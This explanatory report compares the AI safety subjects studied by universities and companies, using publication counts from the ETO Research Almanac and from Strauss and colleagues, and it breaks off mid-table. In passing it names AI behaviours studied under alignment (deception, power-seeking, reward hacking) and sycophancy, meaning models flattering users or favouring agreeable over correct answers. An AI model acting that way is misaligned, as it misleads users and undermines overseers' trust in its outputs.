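# Safety research subjects in academic and industry AI publications

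## What is being compared, and how are papers sorted and counted?

AI safety research is work on preventing or reducing the harm that AI systems cause. Both universities and the companies that build these systems do this work, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People who follow the field often say that universities study fairness, privacy and robustness, while companies study interpretability, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and scalable oversight.

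Parts of the claim have support. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) attributed much of the research on fair machine learning, even research meant for industry, to academic groups. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six American universities and wrote that only academic researchers still addressed ethics and bias in generative AI. For a fuller test, we can use publication records to find the papers on each subject, note where their authors work, and count them. Each step involves choices, some of which can reverse the answer.

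### The six subjects

Fairness research deals with unjustified differences in how AI systems treat people or groups, such as whether a hospital's algorithm refers Black patients for extra care less often than equally ill white patients. Privacy research tries to prevent AI systems from exposing personal data used in training or operation. One example is studying whether a stranger can get a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to reproduce a private phone number from its training text. Robustness research aims to keep a system reliable when its inputs are unusual, noisy or hostile. For example, it might test whether a car's camera system still recognises a stop sign that someone has covered in stickers.

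Interpretability research tries to explain what a model computes and why it gives a particular output. Older methods mostly showed which parts of an input most affected the output. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes newer work as an attempt to give a causal account of the steps between input and output. For example, researchers might study which internal computations lead a language model to refuse a dangerous request.

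In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training uses their preferences as a reward signal so that the model produces more of what they liked. This is useful because judging an answer is often easier than writing a good one. Researchers also study how RLHF can go wrong, for instance whether it teaches models to flatter their users.

Scalable oversight concerns tasks on which people cannot easily judge the answer. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human supervision during training, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The best-known proposal is debate, in which one AI system defends its answer, a second system (often a copy of the first) attacks it, and a person decides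 which system won. Researchers study whether a judge who could not have solved the problem alone will pick the right side.

These subjects overlap. RLHF is a technique and fairness is a goal, so a paper can use RLHF to pursue fairness. In *Whose Safety?*, a study of 69,290 conference papers, Silva (2026) came across research showing that toxicity filters and alignment training (training meant to make models behave as people intend) can disadvantage speakers of African American English. Such a paper could reasonably count under either heading. Silva assigned each paper one class, based on its main focus. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) allowed up to three categories per paper when they coded risks and remedies. With one label per paper, the percentages add up to 100, but a paper's second subject isn't counted.

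### What counts as safety

There is a larger disagreement about whether all six subjects belong to AI safety in the first place.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad meaning, under which any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems is safety research. They accept that many people in the field speak and act as if the term covered only catastrophes caused by future systems. They object to this narrower usage on descriptive grounds, because work on bias, misinformation and privacy has the same aim as work on rogue AI, and on practical grounds, because they want funders and governments to judge each effort on its merits instead of by how it is classified.

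Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar position from a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. They argue that equating safety with threats to human survival excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and breeds resistance to safety measures among people who doubt such threats. The largest group of papers in their review dealt with noise and outliers in data, which is ordinary engineering. Their search method may have affected this result, because "robust" was one of their three main safety search terms and the databases they searched leave out most preprints.

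The narrow meaning, frontier safety, covers only misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. One argument for it is that careful analysis is more useful where uncertainty is high. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations panel. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Silva criticises the narrow meaning for leaving out racism but still uses it for counting, arguing that it determines which risks trigger action under companies' own safety frameworks.

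The definition of "safety" considerably affects a comparison of sectors. Silva's scheme puts fairness and privacy under AI ethics, meaning research on harms to people and groups, and puts the robustness of narrow or already deployed models in a separate class. This excludes from "safety" most of the subjects that universities are said to specialise in. Broad definitions also leave subjects out. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which runs a public dashboard of research output called the Research Almanac, includes bias and robustness but omits most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists safety as one item under "responsible AI", alongside robustness and separate from fairness and privacy. Totals for "safety" from different studies are therefore not comparable. Figures for a single subject are more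 comparable, provided the studies define that subject in roughly the same way.

### Where the papers appear and how studies find them

AI researchers publish in journals, at conferences, on arXiv and on company websites. Conferences matter more than in most sciences because they review and publish full papers, and do so faster than journals. The ten conferences Silva examined grew from 6,946 accepted papers in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, counting only papers with a usable abstract. ArXiv is a free online archive where authors post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed and sometimes never will be. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note in their 2025 review that safety research often appears there first. A study limited to journals would miss a great deal, and even one that covers conferences and arXiv can miss work that companies publish only on their own websites.

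AI safety has no authoritative journal, according to ETO, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone. AI ethics has its own venues, chiefly the conferences FAccT and AIES. Ethics papers are therefore easier to locate than frontier safety papers, which usually appear among thousands of others at general machine learning or language conferences. About 97% of the frontier safety papers in Silva's sample were at such conferences.

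ArXiv does not solve the problem. Its *Category Taxonomy* has no entry for safety. Authors choose from labels such as:

- machine learning, whose description mentions "robustness, explanation, fairness";
- computation and language, for research on processing human language;
- computers and society, which covers computer ethics, law and policy but also computers in education;
- cryptography and security.

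Many papers carry several labels. A German case study of fairness in algorithmic profiling, for example, appears in arXiv's *Computers and Society* listing with additional labels for machine learning and applied statistics. Using the "computers and society" label to identify fairness papers would capture this one, but it would also include much unrelated work and miss fairness papers labelled only "machine learning".

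Researchers therefore have to pick out the safety papers themselves. The oldest method is keyword search. For their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which gave 2,666 papers, and added 117 by following up citations from influential work. After reading them, they kept only 383, though they excluded some of the rest for being too specialised rather than off the subject. Keyword searches can return irrelevant papers because the important words have several meanings. "Alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two images, and "bias" may be social or purely statistical.

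A trained classifier can use more evidence than a single word. ETO's staff first labelled a set of articles by hand as safety or not. They then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%, meaning at least 74% of a rule's predictions were correct. Together, the rules produced rough labels for a much larger set of articles, and ETO trained its classifier on those. The classifier imitates the staff's judgement on a large scale, and ETO describes the resulting numbers as estimates.

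The newest studies give the job to a language model. In Silva's study a cheap first pass read every title and abstract and kept 8,374 possible ethics or safety papers, erring on the side of inclusion. A second pass, with longer instructions and worked examples of borderline cases, asked how central the concern was to each paper and confirmed 6,408. Silva then ran samples through a model from a different developer. On whether to keep or drop a paper, the two models agreed 98% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

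κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two models still agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper's concern was central enough to count, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers passed that test and the models would often have agreed by chance. The decision about which papers are broadly relevant therefore looks reliable, but the cut-off for papers that mention safety only in passing is less so.

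Strauss and colleagues combined two of these methods. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and had a language model sort the safety papers into eight categories. The search terms fit their interest in generative AI, but would often miss papers on fair credit scoring or on stop signs altered with stickers to fool image classifiers.

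### Whose paper is it?

A paper's sector comes from its authors' affiliations, the institutions printed under their names. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extracted affiliations from conference PDFs and used them to identify papers with both academic and industry authors. Authors at government institutes or nonprofit laboratories belong to neither group.

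Authors with two affiliations are harder to classify. Strauss and colleagues allow one affiliation per author and give preference to the eleven institutions they study. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, lists two of the eleven on the 2026 paper, Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, and the published rule does not cover how to choose between them.

Papers written jointly by several institutions can be counted in two ways. Suppose a paper with 100 citations has four authors, two at OpenAI and two at Stanford. Whole counting credits each institution with one paper and 100 citations, so the paper is counted twice in the totals. Fractional counting, which Strauss and colleagues use, credits each with half a paper and 50 citations. The gap widens with longer author lists. A company with one employee among ten authors gets a full paper under whole counting but a tenth of one under fractional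 counting, so whole counting favors institutions that join many projects in a small role. In Strauss and colleagues' data, switching to fractional counting cut the number of papers by around two-fifths.

### Three kinds of share

A claim that one sector "leads" on a subject can refer to its share of all papers on the subject, the share of its own papers that are on the subject, or its share of the citations. These measures can favor different sectors, as some invented figures show.

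| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 1,000 | 200 |
| Interpretability papers among them | 200 | 80 |
| Citations to the interpretability papers | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Sector's share of all interpretability papers | 71% | 29% |
| Interpretability's share of the sector's safety papers | 20% | 40% |
| Sector's share of interpretability citations | 33% | 67% |

Universities write most of the interpretability papers here, but companies devote twice as large a share of their output to the subject and receive two-thirds of the citations. The common claim about what each sector *favours* is about a subject's share of that sector's own papers. Who does most of the work is measured by each sector's share of all papers on the subject, which depends heavily on the sector's size. Universities publish five times as many papers overall, so they will have more papers on any subject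 unless companies devote more than five times as large a share of their output to it.

The fractional counts by Strauss and colleagues show a similar pattern in real data. The six universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, and the five companies produced 1,527. Safety and reliability made up 12% of the university papers and 16% of the company papers, or roughly 430 papers against 240. The universities therefore published more safety research, but it was a smaller share of their generative AI papers. Across all the generative AI papers, the companies received more citations than the universities, 119,845 against 78,858.

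Citation totals are also the most easily distorted of these measures, because a few famous papers can account for most of the citations. Strauss and colleagues count 17,709 citations for OpenAI, but their data appear to lack its paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which alone has about 13,000.

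## What does the ETO Research Almanac show about companies and universities?

The Research Almanac covers far more organisations than the eleven that Strauss and colleagues compared. ETO builds it with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its AI safety page lists the countries, organisations and companies that publish the most on the subject. We can use this page to compare how much safety research the leading universities and companies publish, but not which safety subjects they study.

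### How the Almanac finds and counts articles

The Almanac's data come from the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* lists five sources for it: OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv, The Lens and Papers with Code. The corpus includes preprints as well as journal and conference papers. Software merges duplicates, so a preprint and its later conference version should count as one article, dated to the earlier year. Affiliations are recorded for each article, so if a researcher moves from Stanford to Google, the older papers still count for Stanford.

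An article appears on the safety page if one classifier marks it as AI research and a second marks it as safety research. For the second classifier, ETO staff hand-labelled 2,806 articles after reading their titles and abstracts. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles using the same written definition, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time.

Of the 83 labelling rules, 69 were based on particular words or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year, and the other 14 on groups of articles with similar wording. ETO applied the rules to the hand-labelled articles and 15,000 others to train the classifier.

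In testing, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. In other words, about 27 of every 100 articles it marked as safety were wrong by the staff's judgement, and it missed about 20 of every 100 real safety articles. In a total, these errors partly cancel out:

estimated true total = articles marked as safety × precision / recall ≈ 0.92 × articles marked as safety

This correction is valid only if the test articles resemble the rest of the corpus. They may not, because ETO took some of its labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety papers are rarer in AI research as a whole, so the proportion of false positives could be higher in the full corpus. ETO gives no separate accuracy figures for company and university papers.

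The Almanac uses whole counting. It covers only English-language articles, and the corpus lacks many Chinese journals, so the counts for Chinese organisations may be too low.

### What ETO includes in AI safety

ETO defines AI safety research as work on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. If the makers' intentions aren't stated, ETO makes reasonable assumptions, for example that the makers of a self-driving car don't want it to kill people. Safety must also be the paper's main subject, so a paper about something else doesn't count just because it includes a short impact assessment.

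The definition covers five of the six subjects in the common claim, at least in part:

| Subject | Coverage in ETO's definition |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Includes bias in AI systems and ways to implement a chosen idea of fairness; excludes theory about which idea is right |
| Privacy | Excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Robustness | Includes hostile inputs, noisy data and conditions that differ from training |
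| Interpretability | Includes it, under the name "explainability" |
| RLHF | Not named, but fits under alignment with human values and intentions |
| Scalable oversight | Not named, but fits under alignment, monitoring and control |

The safety page therefore cannot test whether universities do more privacy research than companies. A university could publish hundreds of papers on training models without exposing medical records and get almost no credit for them. (ETO has separate Almanac pages on information privacy and adversarial machine learning.)

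Other exclusions could also affect the comparison. ETO leaves out research agendas, normative arguments about ethics and most policy research. Much of this work probably comes from universities, so leaving it out would lower their counts. ETO also considers a paper less likely to qualify if the authors treat better benchmark scores as key evidence of its value, which could exclude some company papers that present RLHF mainly as a way to improve model performance. ETO doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

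### Counts for the leading organisations

The table below gives the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures for 2019–2024. The left side lists the eight universities and public institutes in the Almanac's overall top ten, which also includes Google and Microsoft. The right side lists the ten leading companies.

| University or institute | Articles | Citations per article | Company | Articles | Citations per article |
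|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | Google | 363 | 199.5 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | IBM | 241 | 45.0 |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 | Amazon | 194 | 59.0 |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | Tencent | 162 | 73.6 |
| UC Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | Alibaba | 125 | 77.9 |
| Georgia Tech | 358 | 53.0 | Meta | 124 | 70.5 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 27.5 | Robert Bosch | 93 | 59.6 |
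| | | | Nvidia | 83 | 61.2 |
| | | | Baidu | 76 | 63.1 |

Google's row can appear without a name, but other ETO data confirm that the row is Google's. ETO's page on autonomy, which covers research such as self-driving technology, has a similar unnamed American company in first place. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* includes Google among the leading companies on that page.

The universities clearly publish more. The seven in the table have 3,241 article credits between them, against 1,787 for the ten companies. (The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state research body, so it isn't part of this sum.)

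The companies' articles receive more citations, but this is mostly because of Google. Weighted by number of articles, the ten companies average 97 citations per article and the seven universities 68. Without Google, the companies' average falls to 71. IBM's average is lower than that of six of the seven universities.

Google's average citation count depends heavily on its most cited papers. Of its 363 safety articles, 119 (about a third) are among the 10% most cited safety articles, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's. These 119 articles average 540 citations each and account for about 64,000 of Google's 72,000 citations. Google's other 244 articles average about 33, compared with 24 for Carnegie Mellon's articles outside the top 10%.

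OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten leading companies. Baidu is tenth with 76 articles, so each of them has at most 76 in the Almanac, although this may reflect missing papers as well as low output. ETO doesn't combine subsidiaries with their parent companies, and its autonomy page lists "DeepMind (Google)" separately from Google. Google's count of 363 articles may therefore leave out papers whose authors gave only DeepMind as their affiliation.

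### How much of the total comes from companies?

We can estimate the total number of safety articles from the country figures. The Almanac credits 11,829 articles to the United States and gives its share as 21%:

11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,000 articles

1,787 / 56,000 ≈ 3%

The Chinese figures, 6,772 articles and 12%, give almost the same total. The ten companies' credits therefore come to about 3% of all safety articles. This is a poor estimate of how much safety research companies do.

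The figure overstates the number of separate articles because it counts papers by more than one company more than once. A paper by Google and Microsoft, for example, adds two to the 1,787 but only one to the 56,000. Whole counting also gives companies full credit for papers they write with universities, so even a count without duplicates would overstate how much of the work companies did.

The figure is too low because articles without affiliations count toward the total but can't be credited to any company. There are probably many such articles. The ten leading countries have 31,796 credits, about 56% of the total, and some international papers are counted for more than one country. Accounting for the rest would take about 26 more countries that each publish as much as Japan, which is tenth with 931 articles. More likely, many articles have no recorded country. If a third of all articles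 had no usable affiliation, for example, the ten companies' credits would equal nearly 5% of the remainder.

The figure also leaves out every company below tenth place. ETO sorts organisations into companies, educational institutions, nonprofits and government bodies where it can, but the safety page doesn't give totals for these groups. The true share for companies could therefore be well above 3%, though it would have to be many times higher to approach the universities' share.

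### Why did the American share fall so quickly?

The Almanac's results have changed considerably over three releases. The figures for 2024 come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, and those for 2025 come from its *Still a drop in the bucket*.

| | 2024 release | 2025 release | 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
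| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (estimated above) |
| US share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| US share of the most-cited articles | 58% | 44% | 30% |

Some of the American decline may be real. US output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, the slowest growth among the ten leading countries, while China's grew by 365% and India's by 1,481%.

However, slower growth can't explain the change between the last two releases. In the 2025 release, 30% of the 45,000 articles were American, or about 13,500. The 2026 release dropped 2018 and added 2024. Since American output was growing, this should have raised the American count, but the count fell to 11,829. ETO must have removed some American articles from the data or stopped crediting them to the United States.

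A change that ETO made in October 2025 probably accounts for much of this. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the corpus now uses ETO's own software to identify authors' organisations, instead of relying mostly on its suppliers' data. The software added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but it also corrected errors, which ETO warned had lowered some publication counts. In the same update, ETO removed Web of Science, a commercial database, which reduced the number of publications in the corpus by about 7%. Taking 7% off the 13,500 American articles would still leave about 12,600. ETO found that the loss was fairly even across regions, so it should have had little effect on any country's share.

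The earlier fall in the American share, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain because China's share didn't change and Europe's went from 19% to 18%. Either the rest of the world's share rose sharply in one year or more articles had no recorded country.

Affiliation data have worsened in OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million journal articles from large commercial publishers. In the September 2025 version of OpenAlex, 95% of the articles published in 2023 had a recorded institution, but only 61% of those published in 2025 did. The decline began with articles from 2024, the last year in the current Almanac. Jahn attributed it partly to publishers that don't share affiliations with Crossref, which supplies data to OpenAlex, and partly to apparent technical problems at OpenAlex. The effect on the Almanac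 may be smaller, because ETO has other sources and many AI papers appear at conferences or on arXiv instead of in journals.

Google's fall in the rankings also looks like a result of revised data. It ranked first among organisations for safety articles in the 2025 release, ahead of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but seventh in the 2026 release. The two releases share five of their six years, so Google's output in 2024 would have had to be extremely low, or its rivals' extremely high, to cause such a drop by itself. The new software may credit some papers to other names within Google, but ETO hasn't explained the drop. The data don't support the conclusion that Google cut back on safety research.

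### What the Map of Science adds

The Almanac's main limitation for our question is that its safety page treats safety as a single topic. The page lists 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon and 363 from Google, but it doesn't show how many are about fairness, interpretability or other subjects.

ETO's Map of Science sorts research into clusters of related papers, originally based on which papers cite each other. In its 2024 release, ETO used the map to find prominent, fast-growing clusters within safety research. Their themes included data poisoning (tampering with training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike those in training). These are mostly fairness, robustness and interpretability topics, but ETO didn't say which organisations worked on each.

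An earlier study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), used the map to examine robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, which includes RLHF, a system learns what its goal should be, often from human behaviour or feedback. Toner and Acharya began with keywords such as "adversarial example" and "human feedback", and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of the keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading some of the titles in each cluster, they kept 13. They then checked a random sample of papers from each and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the sample seemed relevant.

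This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. Multiplying the size of each cluster by its estimated share of relevant papers gives a rough size for each subject:

| Subject | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500–2,900 |

Reward learning has a range because Toner and Acharya give two estimates for each of two of the clusters. For one cluster, they put the share of relevant papers at 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix.

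Most of the robustness research was about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. The reward learning papers were mainly about robots, such as robots that copy a person's movements. Toner and Acharya suspected that much of this work had little to do with safety and aimed instead to make robots more responsive to their users. We can therefore learn little from their figures about how companies now use RLHF to train chatbots.

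The study compares countries and regions but not companies and universities. The United States led in all three subjects. China's robustness research grew quickly between 2018 and 2020, but China published much less on interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. Toner and Acharya suggested that European privacy law might have encouraged interpretability research, since some people read the law as giving users a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

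The study names the most-cited papers in each subject, and two of them don't fit the common claim about sectors. Google researchers wrote *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), one of the two most-cited robustness papers. The most-cited interpretability paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), came from New York University. Two papers are too few to establish what each sector usually studies, but they show that neither subject was exclusive to one sector in its early years.

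Researchers can't simply update the 2022 study, because its clusters no longer exist. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) now forms clusters from similarities in wording as well as citations, and its *Big changes to the Map of Science* warns that the nearly 92,000 new clusters don't correspond one-to-one to the old ones.

However, the newer data would allow a better comparison. Users of the map can now filter for clusters with a high proportion of safety research. In July 2026 ETO published a dataset that, according to ETO's *Documentation*, includes the leading author organisations in each cluster. A researcher could check whether companies or universities appear most often in the clusters on fairness or interpretability. This would still leave out smaller contributors, since the dataset lists only the top organisations.

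ETO has applied its safety classifier to OpenAlex, so a researcher could also sort the papers it marks as safety by subject and look up each author's institution. That would give the breakdown by subject and sector that the Almanac lacks, but it would depend on OpenAlex's affiliation data, which are much less complete for journal articles from 2024 onwards.

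## Do leading companies and leading universities study different safety subjects?

Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by both subject and sector, which ETO's safety page doesn't do. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Measured by citations, bias research was far more prominent at the universities, and alignment research was one of the main reasons the companies led. Both results fit the common claim. The evidence on privacy and interpretability is less clear, and the study's categories don't allow a comparison of research on robustness.

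### How the researchers sorted the papers

The researchers searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that contained any of eight terms in the title or abstract. They added research papers and blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not from those of the other nine institutions. They left out product promotions and system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Removing duplicates, editorials and corrections left 9,439 papers.

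They then selected the safety papers in two steps. First, they kept only papers with at least one of 23 terms, including "safety", "risk", "evaluation" and "trust", which removed about half. Second, they used a language model to identify which of the remaining papers concerned safety and reliability, meaning work that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models more reliable. This left 1,178 papers, about one in eight of the original set.

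Of the six subjects in the common claim, fairness, privacy, robustness, interpretability and oversight each have a term on the keyword list, but human feedback doesn't. A paper on RLHF would be excluded unless its title or abstract also mentioned another listed term, such as "alignment" or "evaluation". This may have lowered the count for human feedback, which people associate with companies.

Finally, a language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of eight categories:

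| Category | What it covers | Subjects from the common claim |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Benchmarks, audits and other tests of a model's abilities, risks and flaws | Robustness to small changes |
| Alignment | Making models act as people intend; also deception, power-seeking and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing what the designers wanted) | Probably RLHF and scalable oversight, though the definition names neither |
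| Ethics and bias | Bias in data and training, harm to marginalised groups | Fairness |
| Privacy and security | Privacy violations, hostile attacks, misuse, theft of models | Privacy; robustness to hostile inputs |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models behave and reach decisions | Interpretability |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Effects of products on the market, such as addiction, persuasion, flattery and misinformation | None |
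| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and company disclosures | None |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Risks from AI systems that act on their own or interact with each other | None |

The study has no separate category for robustness. A paper on whether small changes in wording cause a chatbot to make mistakes would probably go under testing, while one on deliberately hostile inputs would go under privacy and security, so we can't tell from this study which sector does more robustness research. We also can't compare the sectors' work on RLHF or scalable oversight, because the study groups both with many other subjects under alignment.

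The sorting may also contain many errors. Unlike ETO, Strauss and colleagues didn't report how often their classifier agreed with human readers. They also name three OpenAI models (o3-mini, o4-mini and 4o-mini) in different descriptions of the sorting, so it would be hard to repeat exactly.

### Which subjects differ between the sectors?

The paper has no table of results by subject and sector. Its main charts give each of the eleven institutions a bar divided into the eight subjects, with numbers only on segments of at least ten papers or 150 citations. Only 27 of the 88 combinations of institution and subject have a printed number of papers. Those numbers add up to 524, out of a total of 693 papers under fractional counting. Nearly a quarter of the papers are therefore in segments without a number, so the charts don't give exact totals for each subject and sector. Strauss and colleagues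 have published their data and code, which other researchers could use to calculate those totals.

Ethics and bias was far more prominent in the universities' citations than in the companies'. This fits the claim that universities favour fairness, at least for generative AI. But the charts don't support the stronger statement by Strauss and colleagues that only academic researchers still address the subject. Each of the five companies could have nine papers on it without any of them appearing in the printed numbers, and those 45 papers would make up 18% of the companies' safety research.

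Other parts of the paper suggest that companies do study bias. The researchers write that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality and address it before release. The classifier could easily have put such work under alignment. The researchers also describe a chart in the appendix, which ranks the eight subjects, as showing companies' priorities. If so, ethics and bias is the companies' fifth-largest subject by number of papers and third-largest by citations. But the caption doesn't mention companies, so the chart may cover both sectors, in which case it isn't evidence of what companies prioritise.

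The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, that attention to issues such as model bias has "waned". Strauss and colleagues kept this wording in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, which *IEEE Access* published in 2026. This claim is easier to defend than the statement that only academics study bias, but it describes a change over time, which a total for the whole period can't establish.

Privacy doesn't fit the common claim as well as fairness does. Privacy and security research stands out at Google DeepMind by number of papers, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to the company's commercial interest in offering AI through secure cloud services. But the category combines two different subjects, so research on training a model without exposing medical records would count the same as research on stopping hackers from stealing the model. Google DeepMind's papers could be mostly about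 security, so their number doesn't show that it does more privacy research than the universities.

The researchers report no clear difference between the sectors in interpretability, and attribute the companies' lead in citations to alignment and testing. In the appendix chart, interpretability and transparency ranks fourth of the eight subjects by both papers and citations. If the chart covers only companies, they published more on privacy and security than on interpretability, although universities are commonly said to focus on privacy and companies on interpretability. Interpretability could still make up a larger share of the companies' research than of the universities', but the paper doesn't give those shares.

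Alignment fits the claim better. It accounts for much of the companies' lead in citations, and the researchers say a handful of papers, including several on learning from human feedback, helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's research and products prominent. The lead would have been larger if the data had included OpenAI's best-known RLHF paper. But alignment also covers subjects such as deception and power-seeking, so the results make it plausible that companies lead on RLHF but don't measure that lead. There is no separate evidence on scalable oversight.

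Assigning one subject to each paper makes alignment look larger at the expense of other subjects. For example, the definition of post-deployment risks explicitly includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. But the classifier put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment or other headings. Some of the research on sycophancy came from Anthropic, including a finding that training on human feedback can favour agreeable answers over correct ones. A paper like this is about both alignment and how a product treats its users, so giving it only one label can make a company appear to ignore the second subject.

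The common claim doesn't include testing and evaluation, the largest subject in the appendix chart. Together with alignment, it accounts for much of the companies' citation lead. Unlike the other categories, it describes a method more than a type of harm, so it probably includes work on several of our six subjects. For instance, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give worse career advice to women could be counted here or under ethics and bias. This overlap could distort the comparison if, in fairness papers, one sector tends to build tests and the other tends to propose remedies.

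### Do companies lead in papers or only in citations?

The companies wrote a minority of the papers but received most of the citations. The table combines figures from several parts of the paper.

| | Universities | Companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, whole counting | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety papers, fractional counting | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| All generative AI papers, whole counting | 6,899 | 2,540 | 27% |
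| All generative AI papers, fractional counting | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Citations to all generative AI papers, fractional counting | 78,858 | 119,845 | 60% |

Compared with whole counting, fractional counting increases the companies' share of safety papers in this dataset, because it reduces the universities' total by 45% but the companies' by only 33%. The universities' papers must have had a larger share of authors from other institutions.

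Under whole counting, safety makes up 15% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' share is also larger under fractional counting.

Two of the paper's tables have a row labelled "All Generative AI" that seems to leave out the safety papers, which makes these shares easy to miscalculate. In the whole-counting table, the row lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers. These add up to 8,261, which is 1,178 short of the stated total of 9,439, and 1,178 is the number of safety papers. The fractional figures follow the same pattern. A reader who took the label literally would calculate that safety makes up 20% of the companies' output.

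The figure of 1,178 could also include some papers more than once. The whole counts for the two sectors add up to exactly 1,178, but their sum should be larger than the number of papers, because a paper by Stanford and Google should count for both sectors. The figure may instead be the number of pairings between papers and institutions, since the researchers' final dataset consists of such pairings. A paper by Stanford and MIT would then count twice as well. Fractional counting avoids this double counting.

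Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, but Google DeepMind is the only company that published more safety papers than every university. Strauss and colleagues say the companies' lead in citations is even greater in safety than in generative AI as a whole, though they don't give the sector totals for safety.

Citations of generative AI papers vary widely among the companies. OpenAI's papers average 278 citations each, Meta's 196, Anthropic's 131 and Google DeepMind's 72. Microsoft's average 32, about the same as the University of Washington's 30.

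Companies might receive more citations simply because they choose more popular subjects. To test this, the researchers estimated the probability *p* that a paper is among the 1% most cited:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + subject effect + sector effect + combined effect of subject and sector

The combined effect allows the companies' advantage to vary by subject. After accounting for subject, the researchers found a probability of below about 2% for university papers and as much as 9% for company papers. Differences in subject therefore don't seem to explain the companies' whole lead.

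However, the formula doesn't include the year of publication, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. It also doesn't account for the publicity a paper may get from a well-known product. Strauss and colleagues add that citation totals don't measure originality, since universities often develop the basic ideas that companies later apply and refine.

### Do companies neglect the risks of AI in everyday use?

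Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks that arise once AI products are in use. They base this on a separate search of all the generative AI papers for keywords on eight topics, such as medicine, misinformation and copyright. Some of these topics had already led to lawsuits, and the researchers see lawsuits as a guide to where safety research is needed.

Under fractional counting, the search found 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output) and 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output). The rates per 1,000 papers in the table below adjust for the universities' larger output. The last column gives the share of each topic's papers, across both sectors, that the study classified as safety research.

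| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Classified as safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 26% |
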